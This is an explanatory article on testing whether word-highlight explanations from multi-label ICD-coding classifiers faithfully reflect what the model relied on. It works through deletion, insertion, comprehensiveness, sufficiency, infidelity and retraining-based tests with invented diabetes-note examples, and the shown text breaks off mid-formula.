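# Faithfulness of feature-attribution explanations in multi-label clinical text classifiers

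## What does it mean for highlighted evidence to be faithful?

A clinical text classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns medical codes to a document from a patient's record. Software built around such a model can highlight words in the document as evidence for each code. The highlights come from feature attribution methods, which score each word for how much it influenced a particular output of the model. A highlight is faithful to the extent that the output depended on the highlighted words. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the code is correct or whether a doctor would accept the words as good evidence for it.

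### Coding a hospital stay

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of diagnoses and, in the American versions, procedures. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine in a US hospital. When a patient leaves, the attending doctor writes a summary of the diagnosis and treatment, called a discharge summary. Clinical coders then go through the record and assign ICD codes, and the relevant codes determine a payment group with its own rate. The work is slow and error-prone. Gan and colleagues cite a review of thirty-two studies in which the median accuracy of UK coders was 83.2%, with results ranging from 50% to 98%.

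There is therefore interest in software that suggests codes for a person to review. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* that a coder who reviews a suggestion still has to find the supporting passage by hand. Highlights shorten that search, but relying on them can cause problems.

ICD coding is a multi-label task, in which the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each code on the same document. Several codes can apply at once, since a patient with diabetes may also have kidney failure and a history of smoking. *PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) reports about 17,000 codes in the American ICD-9 list and 140,000 in the ICD-10 lists.

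Most of the public research uses two databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III holds the records of critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012, with ICD-9 codes (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019, with ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

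*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average MIMIC-III discharge summary has 1,485 tokens (roughly, words) and 15.9 codes, out of 8,922 that occur in the data. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average of 16.15 ICD-10 codes per note in a sample of 150 MIMIC-IV notes. A classifier should therefore assign about sixteen codes to a typical note and leave out several thousand others.

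Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) found in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* that about 60% of the codes in MIMIC-III appear fewer than ten times. This matters for explanations as well as accuracy, because a model trained on so few examples can easily associate a code with something its notes share only by chance.

### From note to codes

Most of the classifiers in this field share one layout, and the explanation methods make little sense without it.

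Software first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and this step limits what can count as evidence. Mullenbach and colleagues, for instance, dropped every token that contains no letters, which removes "500" but keeps "250mg". A model trained on such text cannot have used a laboratory value written as a bare number.

An encoder then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that also carries information from the tokens around it. For a note of $N$ tokens, these vectors are $h_1, \dots, h_N$.

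Next comes label-wise attention. The model has to produce thousands of separate answers from one note, and the passage that matters for a heart-failure code is unlikely to be the one that matters for a fracture. So each code $\ell$ gets its own set of weights over the tokens. In the simplest version, the model has learned a vector $u_\ell$ for each code and compares it with every token vector:

$$a_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(u_\ell \cdot h_n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(u_\ell \cdot h_m)}, \qquad v_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{\ell,n}\, h_n$$

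The weights $a_{\ell,n}$ are positive and add up to 1 across the note. The vector $v_\ell$ is therefore a weighted average of the token vectors, a summary of the note for the purposes of code $\ell$ alone. A last layer, with learned numbers $\beta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, turns this summary into a probability:

$$p_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell \cdot v_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

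The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each code has its own sigmoid, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. The system assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold. Many studies use 0.5, which Gan and colleagues criticise, while a 2023 benchmark of these models tuned a single threshold on held-out notes. The threshold also matters for explanations. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.60 leaves the code in place, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 removes it, even though the first fall is much larger.

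Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error between its predicted probabilities and the codes that human coders assigned. The coders' records list the codes for each hospital stay but not the words that justified them, so the model can learn to use any pattern in the text that helps predict a code.

Three designs of this kind are common, and they differ mainly in the encoder. CAML, from Mullenbach and colleagues, uses a convolutional network, in which each vector summarises a short window of neighbouring words, ten in the version that worked best. Vu and colleagues objected that the evidence for a code can be spread across distant parts of a note. Their example is the code for a personal history of prostate cancer, which needs both the phrase "past medical history" and, later in the note, "prostate cancer". Their model, LAAT, uses a recurrent network that runs through the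 note in both directions, so each vector can carry information from anywhere in the text. It also adds a layer to the attention calculation.

PLM-ICD, from Huang and colleagues, keeps LAAT's attention but replaces the encoder with a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that others had trained on biomedical and clinical text. Such encoders typically accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a MIMIC-III note runs to about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore splits the note into segments, encodes each one separately and joins the results before the attention layer. It performed best in the 2023 benchmark, though Gan and colleagues note that every model there struggled with rare codes.

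More recent systems use a generative language model to write out the codes, as in *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), which still evaluates on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Edin et al. and Li et al. measured faithfulness in classifiers with label-wise attention.

### A score for every code and every token

A feature-attribution method takes a trained model, a note and one code, and returns a score for each token. Doing this for every code gives a table with codes as rows and tokens as columns. For an average MIMIC-III note, the full table would hold about 13 million scores, but a coder would need only the sixteen or so rows for the codes the system has assigned. The software turns a row into a highlight by keeping the few highest-scoring tokens, or all those above a cut-off. These tokens are the rationale for that code.

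Edin and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Attention-based methods reuse the weights $a_{\ell,n}$ that the model has already computed, so they need almost no extra computation. Most earlier studies of explainable ICD coding used them without comparing them with other methods. A variant, attention rollout, also uses the attention layers inside a transformer encoder.

Gradient-based methods measure how fast the model's output for a code changes with small changes to the numbers that represent a token. InputXGrad multiplies this rate of change by the token's vector and uses the length of the result as the score. Integrated gradients adds up the rates of change along a straight path from a blank input to the real note.

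Perturbation-based methods hide tokens and run the model again. The simplest hides one token at a time and records the change in the code's probability. LIME and KernelSHAP hide many sets of tokens and fit a linear formula to the resulting probabilities. Because they need so many runs, these two methods took Edin and colleagues about 45 minutes per note on an A100 data-centre graphics processor.

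All three families fill in the same table, but in different ways. Edin and colleagues found that attention weights and InputXGrad often ranked different tokens as most important for the same model. If both rankings are meant to show what the model relied on, at least one of them is wrong, and deciding which requires a standard.

### Faithful and plausible

The usual standard comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separates two properties that earlier papers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". A highlight can only point at words, so here "reasoning process" means only which words the prediction depended on and how heavily.

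Highlighted evidence can look plausible without being faithful. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own notes, and nearly every patient whose summary mentions a follow-up at the Larkfield Clinic has type 2 diabetes, because Larkfield runs the local diabetes programme. Many of these notes also mention metformin, a common diabetes drug, but the model's probability for the diabetes code depends almost entirely on the clinic's name. For one note, the probability is 0.94. Removing "metformin" lowers it to 0.93, while removing "Larkfield" lowers it to 0.12. The attribution method nevertheless gives "metformin" the top score, so the coder sees that word highlighted.

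The explanation is false, but the coder is understandably satisfied with it because metformin is decent evidence of diabetes, this patient has diabetes, and the code is right.

The next patient takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, does not have diabetes, and has an appointment with another specialist at Larkfield. The probability is high again, the highlight again lands on "metformin", and a hurried coder lets a wrong diagnosis through. A third patient has diabetes and takes metformin but goes to a different clinic. This time the system leaves the code out, and nobody who had believed the earlier highlights would have expected that. A faithful highlight would have shown "Larkfield" from the start. No coder would accept a clinic's name as grounds for a diagnosis, so the explanation would have been implausible, and very useful to whoever maintains the model. (MIMIC-IV should not teach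 a model this particular trick, because the software that anonymised its notes replaced names and locations with underscores. A hospital that trains on its own records has no such protection.)

Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than an obviously bad one, because it leads people to trust the model without good reason. Edin and colleagues similarly worry that such explanations could persuade medical coders to accept incorrect codes and so put patients at risk.

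A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should therefore normally look wrong. If the model assigned diabetes because of a clinic's name, the explanation should highlight that name, even though it is a bad reason. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests entirely, including comparisons with expert-marked evidence, which measure plausibility.

### Why nobody can simply look

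In the invented case, we were given what the model truly depended on, but we don't have that information for a real model. PLM-ICD has 131 million parameters, and anyone who has them can reproduce every multiplication behind a given probability without knowing which words were responsible for it. Edin and colleagues write that to know which features their own models relied on, they would have needed a perfect attribution method, which is what they were trying to build. Asking people doesn't help either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

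Attention weights don't reliably avoid this problem, even though they are part of the model's calculation and CAML's designers offered them as explanations. Each weight applies to the vector at a position, and by then the encoder has mixed in information from other positions. This mixing reaches across ten words in CAML, and can reach across a whole segment in PLM-ICD and the whole note in LAAT. A large weight at the position of a comma may therefore reflect a drug name two lines up. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in general against accepting a model's built-in explanations without checking them, and they hold attention to the same tests as any other method.

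Even with better access to the model, a row of scores would still treat importance as something each word has by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They attribute it to researchers without endorsing it. Clinical text gives good reason for caution. If a model handles the prostate-cancer history correctly, removing either "past medical history" or "prostate cancer" destroys the evidence for the code, so each phrase could be given full credit. If a note mentions hypertension twice, removing either mention may change nothing, so each could be said to deserve no credit. One could try every combination of present and absent words, but for an average MIMIC-III note that means $2^{1485}$ runs of the model, and someone would still have to decide how to reduce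 the results to one number per word.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what should happen if a highlight were accurate and checking whether it does. These checks are better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and for some input the omission will matter. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. The most common check for highlights is to alter the note and run the model again. Comprehensiveness measures how far the code's probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of it remains when only those words are kept.

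## How do deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests work?

Each test uses a trained model, a note, one code, and a ranking of the note's tokens from most to least important for that code. A researcher removes tokens from the note in that order, or adds them to an empty note, and records the code's probability at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should drop sharply when the first tokens are removed, or rise sharply when they are added. The tests don't require hand-marked evidence, so they work on any note the model can process.

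The tests differ in direction, in how many tokens they cover, and in how they combine the probabilities into a single score. An invented example illustrates these differences.

### A note with four units

Suppose a note has four units, and a model gives the code for type 2 diabetes a probability of 0.90. An attribution method ranks the units in this order: "T2DM" (type 2 diabetes mellitus), "metformin", "HbA1c 9.1%" (a blood test result indicating high blood sugar) and "chest pain". The table shows the probability after each deletion and insertion step.

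| Units removed or added so far | Removing from the full note | Adding to an empty note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "T2DM" | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| and "metformin" | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| and "HbA1c 9.1%" | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| and "chest pain" | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The columns share their end points, because removing everything leaves an empty note and adding everything restores the full one. The values in between give different information. Adding "T2DM" to an empty note raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.55, so it is strong evidence on its own. But removing it from the full note lowers the probability by only 0.20, because the drug and the blood test still indicate diabetes.

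### Area over the perturbation curve

The removal test in its general form comes from image recognition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to judge heatmaps, which colour an image by how much each part mattered to the classifier. They replaced the most relevant region of the image, then the next, and so on, and averaged the fall in the classifier's score over all the steps. They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

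$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ p(x) - p(x^{(k)}) \right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the score for the original input, $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ replacements, and $L$ is the number of replacements. Samek and colleagues then averaged over all their images. The term for $k=0$ is zero because nothing has been replaced yet. For the diabetes note, the falls are 0, 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.85, which gives an AOPC of 0.46. A higher AOPC is better, because a ranking that puts the influential parts first produces large falls early, and these stay in the sum at every later step.

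In the original experiment, the researchers replaced squares of nine by nine pixels with random values. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They stopped each run after 100 regions, about 16% of the image, because they cared about the order of the important regions, not the background.

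They also ran the test with the regions in random order as a baseline. Removing enough of any input will eventually damage a prediction, so a fall in the score is weak evidence unless it exceeds the fall from random removal. On one of the three image collections, heatmaps based on partial derivatives did worse than random order, so the test can show that a method is worse than chance as well as rank it against other methods.

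### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*, along with a new attribution method for images. The deletion score is the area under the curve of predicted probability against the fraction of the image removed, starting with the most important pixels. A good ranking makes the probability drop steeply, so the area is small. The insertion score is calculated in the same way as pixels are restored in order of importance, and a good ranking gives a large area.

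In the diabetes note each step covers a quarter of the units. Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{deletion} = 0.25 \left( \tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.15 + \tfrac{0.05}{2} \right) = 0.43$$

$$\text{insertion} = 0.25 \left( \tfrac{0.05}{2} + 0.55 + 0.80 + 0.88 + \tfrac{0.90}{2} \right) = 0.68$$

Deletion and AOPC are nearly the same measurement, except that deletion uses the area below the curve and AOPC uses the area above it. Subtracting the deletion area from the starting probability gives 0.47, close to the AOPC of 0.46, and the small difference arises because the two formulas treat the end points differently.

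Attribution methods can have similar scores on these tests. For one standard image classifier, the deletion scores were 0.108 for RISE and 0.122 for LIME, and the insertion scores were 0.727 for RISE and 0.694 for LIME.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled in the missing pixels differently for each test. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred image, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion, they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings.

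Text has no obvious equivalent of blurring an image, so researchers either delete tokens or replace them with a mask token, a standard placeholder. Deletion shifts all the text that follows, which in PLM-ICD would also move words from one segment to another. Masking keeps the remaining words in their original positions. Both methods can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in probability may reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the loss of evidence.

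### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two scores most common in language research come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They adapted the scores from earlier work. Both apply to a rationale $r$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

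Here $x \setminus r$ is the note without the rationale. If the rationale is "T2DM" and "metformin", comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Confusingly, a high sufficiency score means that the rationale was insufficient.

In their study of medical coding, Edin and colleagues interpret poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores as signs of different mistakes. Low comprehensiveness suggests that the attribution method ranked many unimportant tokens near the top, so removing them has little effect on the prediction. High sufficiency suggests that it ranked many important tokens near the bottom, so the top tokens alone cannot support the prediction.

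Reversing the diabetes ranking produces both mistakes at once. Averaged over the top one, two and three units, the original ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0.16. The reversed ranking, with "chest pain" first and "T2DM" last, has a comprehensiveness of 0.16 and a sufficiency of 0.48. The scores swap because sufficiency is comprehensiveness with the order of removal reversed, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalized AOPC*. Keeping only the top tokens is the same as removing all the others.

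Both readings need care because a poor score can also come from how the evidence is arranged in the note. If a note mentions hypertension twice, for example, a rationale containing only one mention can have a comprehensiveness close to zero even though the model relies on the word. DeYoung and colleagues allow for this by holding that a rationale should be sufficient but may not be comprehensive.

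The reverse happens when a code needs two phrases together, as the code for a history of prostate cancer does. A rationale that contains only one of the phrases could score very well on comprehensiveness and very poorly on sufficiency. Reporting both scores at least reveals these cases.

Someone also has to decide how many of the top-scored tokens go into the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues first used a fixed number for each dataset, equal to the average length of the evidence that people had marked. This is cheap, since each prediction needs only two extra runs of the model, but the result depends on the cut-off. They therefore also averaged over five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

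$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \left[ p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k) \right]$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is 5 and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to the $k$-th cut-off. They averaged sufficiency in the same way and called both averages AOPC scores, following Samek and colleagues.

For an average MIMIC-III note of 1,485 tokens, these cut-offs would remove about 15, 74, 149, 297 and 743 tokens. Even 15 tokens is a long highlight for one code, and 743 is half the note. A score averaged over the cut-offs describes the ranking as a whole, and may be a poor guide to the few words a coder sees.

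The ERASER results also show why the random baseline is worth keeping. On movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.33. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores, and the two had the same sufficiency. Without the baseline, 0.037 could be mistaken for a weak but real signal.

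### Choices that change the numbers

Papers often calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency in slightly different ways, so a single ranking of the same four units can produce all of the following scores.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Top unit only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Top two units only | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Mean over the top one, two and three | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Mean over all four steps | 0.58 | 0.33 |
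| Mean over the top one to three, divided by 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Mean over the top one to three, in log-odds | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| Mean over the top one to three, rescaled as in Zhao and Aletras | 0.57 | 0.82 (higher is better) |

The number of tokens has the largest effect on the probability scores here. A single cut-off matches what a user sees if the software always highlights that many words, but a different cut-off could favour a different method. Averaging over several cut-offs is less arbitrary, though the result still depends on the last one included. Including the fourth unit doubles the sufficiency score, because that step compares the full note with an empty one, which adds the same penalty to every ranking.

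The results also depend on which model output is scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows the score to be either a probability or a logit, which is the input to the model's final sigmoid and equals the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In probabilities, the four removals lower the score by 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, so "chest pain" looks clearly the least important. In log-odds, they lower it by 1.35, 1.25, 1.33 and 1.21, which are nearly equal. The two scales differ because the sigmoid is flat near 0 and 1, so a given change in the logit moves the probability less there than in the middle. Probabilities are closer to what a coder sees, while log-odds are closer to the sum that the model's last layer computes.

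Dividing the fall in probability by the original probability gives the fall as a proportion. Falls from 0.95 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.05 are both 0.50, but the first is 53% of the starting value and the second is 91%. Without the division, codes that the model predicts confidently have more influence on an average because their probabilities can fall further.

Some papers also replace negative values with zero, which is called clipping. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Sufficiency can also be negative. LIME had a sufficiency of −0.154 on one of their question-answering datasets, so the model was on average more confident with only the selected words than with the full passage.

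Clipping negative test scores to zero hides some errors. InputXGrad, for example, scores each word by the length of a vector, which cannot be negative, so a word that counts strongly against a code can appear at the top of its ranking. If removing that word raises the code's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the unclipped test score is −0.05, but the clipped score is zero, the same as for a word with no influence.

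Another method, which DeYoung and colleagues credit to Serrano and Smith, counts how many tokens must be removed before the decision flips, regardless of how far the probability falls. The diabetes code disappears after two removals with a threshold of 0.5 and after three with a threshold of 0.3. This count is easy to explain to users because it concerns the code itself, not a probability they may never see. However, any arbitrariness in the choice of threshold also affects the count.

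*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) combines several of these changes. To get sufficiency, it counts any negative fall in probability as zero and subtracts the fall from 1, so higher is better. It then rescales both sufficiency and comprehensiveness by how far the probability falls when the input is blank, which is 0.85 in the diabetes note. Each score is then divided by the score of a random ranking, so a result above 1 is better than random. Lower is better in the original version of sufficiency, so comparing the two versions without accounting for this would lead to the opposite conclusion.

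Zhao and Aletras also report "soft" versions, which perturb each token in proportion to its attribution score instead of keeping or removing it whole. Ordinary comprehensiveness favoured a French model over its multilingual counterpart by a wide margin, 1.51 to 1.06, but soft comprehensiveness was 1.10 for both.

### The version used for medical coding

Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with mask tokens, divided each fall by the original probability, clipped it at zero and averaged over the top 100 tokens. Writing $T_i$ for the $i$ highest-ranked tokens, their two scores are

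$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=0}^{K} \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus T_i))}{p(x)}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=0}^{K} \frac{\max(0,\; p(x) - p(T_i))}{p(x)}$$

with $K = 100$. In the first formula the model sees the note with the top $i$ tokens masked. In the second it sees the top $i$ tokens with everything else masked.

They stopped at 100 tokens because including every token pushed sufficiency close to zero and comprehensiveness close to one, which made differences hard to see. This happens because the notes are long. Suppose one method needs 20 tokens to bring a code's probability near zero in a 2,000-token note, and a worse method needs 60. Their scores differ clearly when averaged over the first 100 steps, but are almost the same when averaged over all 2,000, because with either method the probability is already near zero for at least 97% of those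 steps.

Stopping early also saves time, as Edin and colleagues point out. Masking a 2,000-token note one token at a time takes about 2,000 model runs for each code and direction, and the limit cuts this to about 100. A note with sixteen codes still needs about 3,200 runs.

The limit also affects what the model reads. In a note of 2,000 tokens, at every step, the comprehensiveness test leaves at least 95% of the text in place, while the sufficiency test masks at least 95% of it. The comprehensiveness score therefore measures the model's behaviour on notes missing a little text, and the sufficiency score measures it on notes that are almost entirely blank.

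### Tests that use the scores as well as the order

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two curves depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. Suppose the attribution method gave "T2DM" a score of 0.40, "metformin" 0.25, "HbA1c 9.1%" 0.15 and "chest pain" 0.05. Multiplying every score by ten, or moving the first three closer together without changing their order, would not change any of the results so far. Other tests treat the scores as predictions of how far the output will fall.

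*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses an image of a handwritten zero to motivate such a test. The researchers removed pixels in the order ranked by occlusion, which scores each pixel by hiding it alone, and in the order ranked by integrated gradients. The classifier's output changed faster with the occlusion ranking at first, but the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. The researchers concluded that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better describes the joint effect of pixels.

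To examine this systematically, they defined a property called sensitivity-$n$. An attribution method has it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores $a_i$ add up to the change in output when all of $S$ is removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = p(x) - p(x \setminus S)$$

The diabetes scores add up to 0.85, which equals the fall from the full note to the empty one, so they pass for $n=4$. They fail for smaller sets. The score for "T2DM" predicts a fall of 0.40, but the actual fall is 0.20. The scores for "T2DM" and "metformin" together predict a fall of 0.65, but the actual fall is 0.50.

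None of the five methods in the paper can pass the test for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, with each feature contributing independently, because one number per feature cannot describe all the ways in which features interact. The researchers therefore measured how close each method came. For a given $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features, added up the scores in each set, and calculated the Pearson correlation between these sums and the actual changes in output. Occlusion did best for very small sets and got worse as the sets grew. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect, as expected for a nearly linear model.

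Faithfulness correlation also correlates summed scores with output changes over random subsets of features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, where they proposed judging explanations by high faithfulness, low sensitivity and low complexity.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error, which they called infidelity:

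$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I} \left[ \left( I^{\top} a - \left( p(x) - p(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right]$$

Here, $I$ is a random change to the input and $a$ is the list of scores. If each unit of the note counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, $I^{\top} a$ is the sum of the scores of the removed units. The formula also covers other changes, such as adding noise or moving towards several different blank inputs. Lower values of the formula are better.

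For the diabetes scores, the average squared error over the six partial removals in the first table is 0.014. Scores of 0.25, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.13 would put the units in the same order and have the same total, but their error is 0.024. Multiplying the original scores by ten would not change the correlation but would greatly increase the infidelity, because the score for "T2DM" would then imply a fall of 4 in a number that cannot exceed 1.

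The result also depends heavily on the changes that the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues proved that if the test removes one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is occlusion. If the changes are vanishingly small, it is the plain gradient, and a particular distribution over subsets leads to the Shapley values that KernelSHAP approximates. Choosing the changes therefore goes a long way towards choosing the winner. (The "sensitivity" in their title is something else again. It measures how much an explanation shifts when the input barely changes, and an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.)

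Random subsets are also poorly suited to long notes. If five tokens in a 1,485-token note carry the evidence for a code, a random set of 100 tokens will miss all five about 70% of the time. Most draws would therefore show how the model responds to losing background text, whereas ranked removal starts with the words the software would highlight.

The appropriate test depends on what the software shows. If it highlights words uniformly, a coder sees only which words scored highest, so a test of their order is enough. If it shades words by score or prints the scores as percentages, the coder also sees how much each word supposedly mattered, which comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot check. Tests of order and tests of score size can give conflicting results for the same pair of explanations, as Shanklin and colleagues prove for infidelity against both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

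## Does removing words test the explanation or confuse the model?

All of these tests run the model on texts that no clinician would write. In the diabetes note, the probability falls from 0.90 for the full text to 0.55 when only "T2DM" remains. The drop may mean that the missing words mattered, or it may mean that the model responds erratically to a page of mask tokens. Such a page is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the complete discharge summaries in the training data.

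In medical coding, the objection applies mostly to sufficiency, which tests the model on notes that are almost entirely blank. With the 100-token limit, comprehensiveness removes only a small part of a long note, and what remains still looks much like a discharge summary.

### Where the model's answer comes from

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that when a model does worse after losing some of its input, nobody can tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input that remains. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but think this argument is too weak. They reply that with a single trained model the cause is clear, because someone replaced the words and the output changed,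 and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues' own argument is about what determines the model's output on a masked text. They imagine a BERT model (a widely used transformer for text) that learns to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, so every importance score compares the model's output for a word with its output for that token. Because the training data contained no mask tokens, the output for the token depends largely on the pretrained weights, the random starting values and the training settings. People expect an importance score to describe what the model learned from data, so they call scores that break this expectation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

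For example, a hospital could train the same classifier twice with different random seeds and get two models that agree on every real note. If one model gives the label a probability of 0.55 when every token except "T2DM" is masked, and the other gives it 0.80, the same highlight has a sufficiency of 0.35 in the first model and 0.10 in the second. The difference comes only from how the models respond to masked text.

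There is evidence that ordinary models respond badly to masks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on classification tasks in the usual way and then masked every token. RoBERTa did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. Its pretraining masks only about 15% of tokens, and the researchers suspect that later training without masks erases what it learned about them.

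### Ways to remove a word

Researchers have several ways to take a word out of a text, and each changes what a transformer receives.

| Rule | What the transformer receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | Later words change position, and distant words become neighbours |
| Mask token | A placeholder vector | Other positions still draw information from the placeholder |
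| Padding, with attention switched off | A position that no other token can draw on | The text has holes in places where training texts had none |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's vector | The model still adds position information and rescales the result, so the vector is not neutral |
| Sampled replacement | Another real word | The new word may be evidence for or against the code |

Padding tokens normally fill short texts up to a common length, and the software sets the model to ignore them. If a padding token is inserted without that setting, the model processes a vector it has never had to process before.

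Hase and colleagues measured how much these rules disturb a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and on SST-2, which contains film-review sentences. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, the same ones for every rule, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule. For sampled replacement, they averaged over words to which a language model gave a high probability in the gap.

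Replacing words with mask tokens or switching off attention to them lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on the film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than switching off attention did. Sampled replacement was regularly more than ten points worse than the best rule.

Accuracy only roughly measures how unusual an input is for the model. A replacement word can lower accuracy by reversing a sentence's meaning, even when the sentence still reads naturally. In clinical notes, a replacement is also likely to restore the evidence that was removed. Given "continue ___ for T2DM", a language model will probably suggest metformin or another diabetes drug.

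The result for mask tokens also depends on pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on inputs containing mask tokens, but CAML and LAAT had no such pretraining, so a mask token may be as unlike their training data as a vector of zeros.

### Retraining on damaged notes

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the model after removing features. An attribution method first ranks the features of every training and test example. The researcher then removes the top-ranked share, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the ranking has identified useful information. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to explain the fall. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each share removed.

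Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that repeated information can hide a good ranking, because accuracy may not fall until all the features carrying the same information are gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes the attributions again for the new model, and repeats this until no tokens are left. On artificial data with sixteen features, four of them informative and interchangeable, Recursive ROAR matched the known correct result and plain ROAR did not.

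They summarise each experiment with a score called RACU (relative area between curves). Let $p(r)$ be the model's performance after masking a share $r$ of the tokens in order of importance, and $b(r)$ its performance after masking the same share at random. Then

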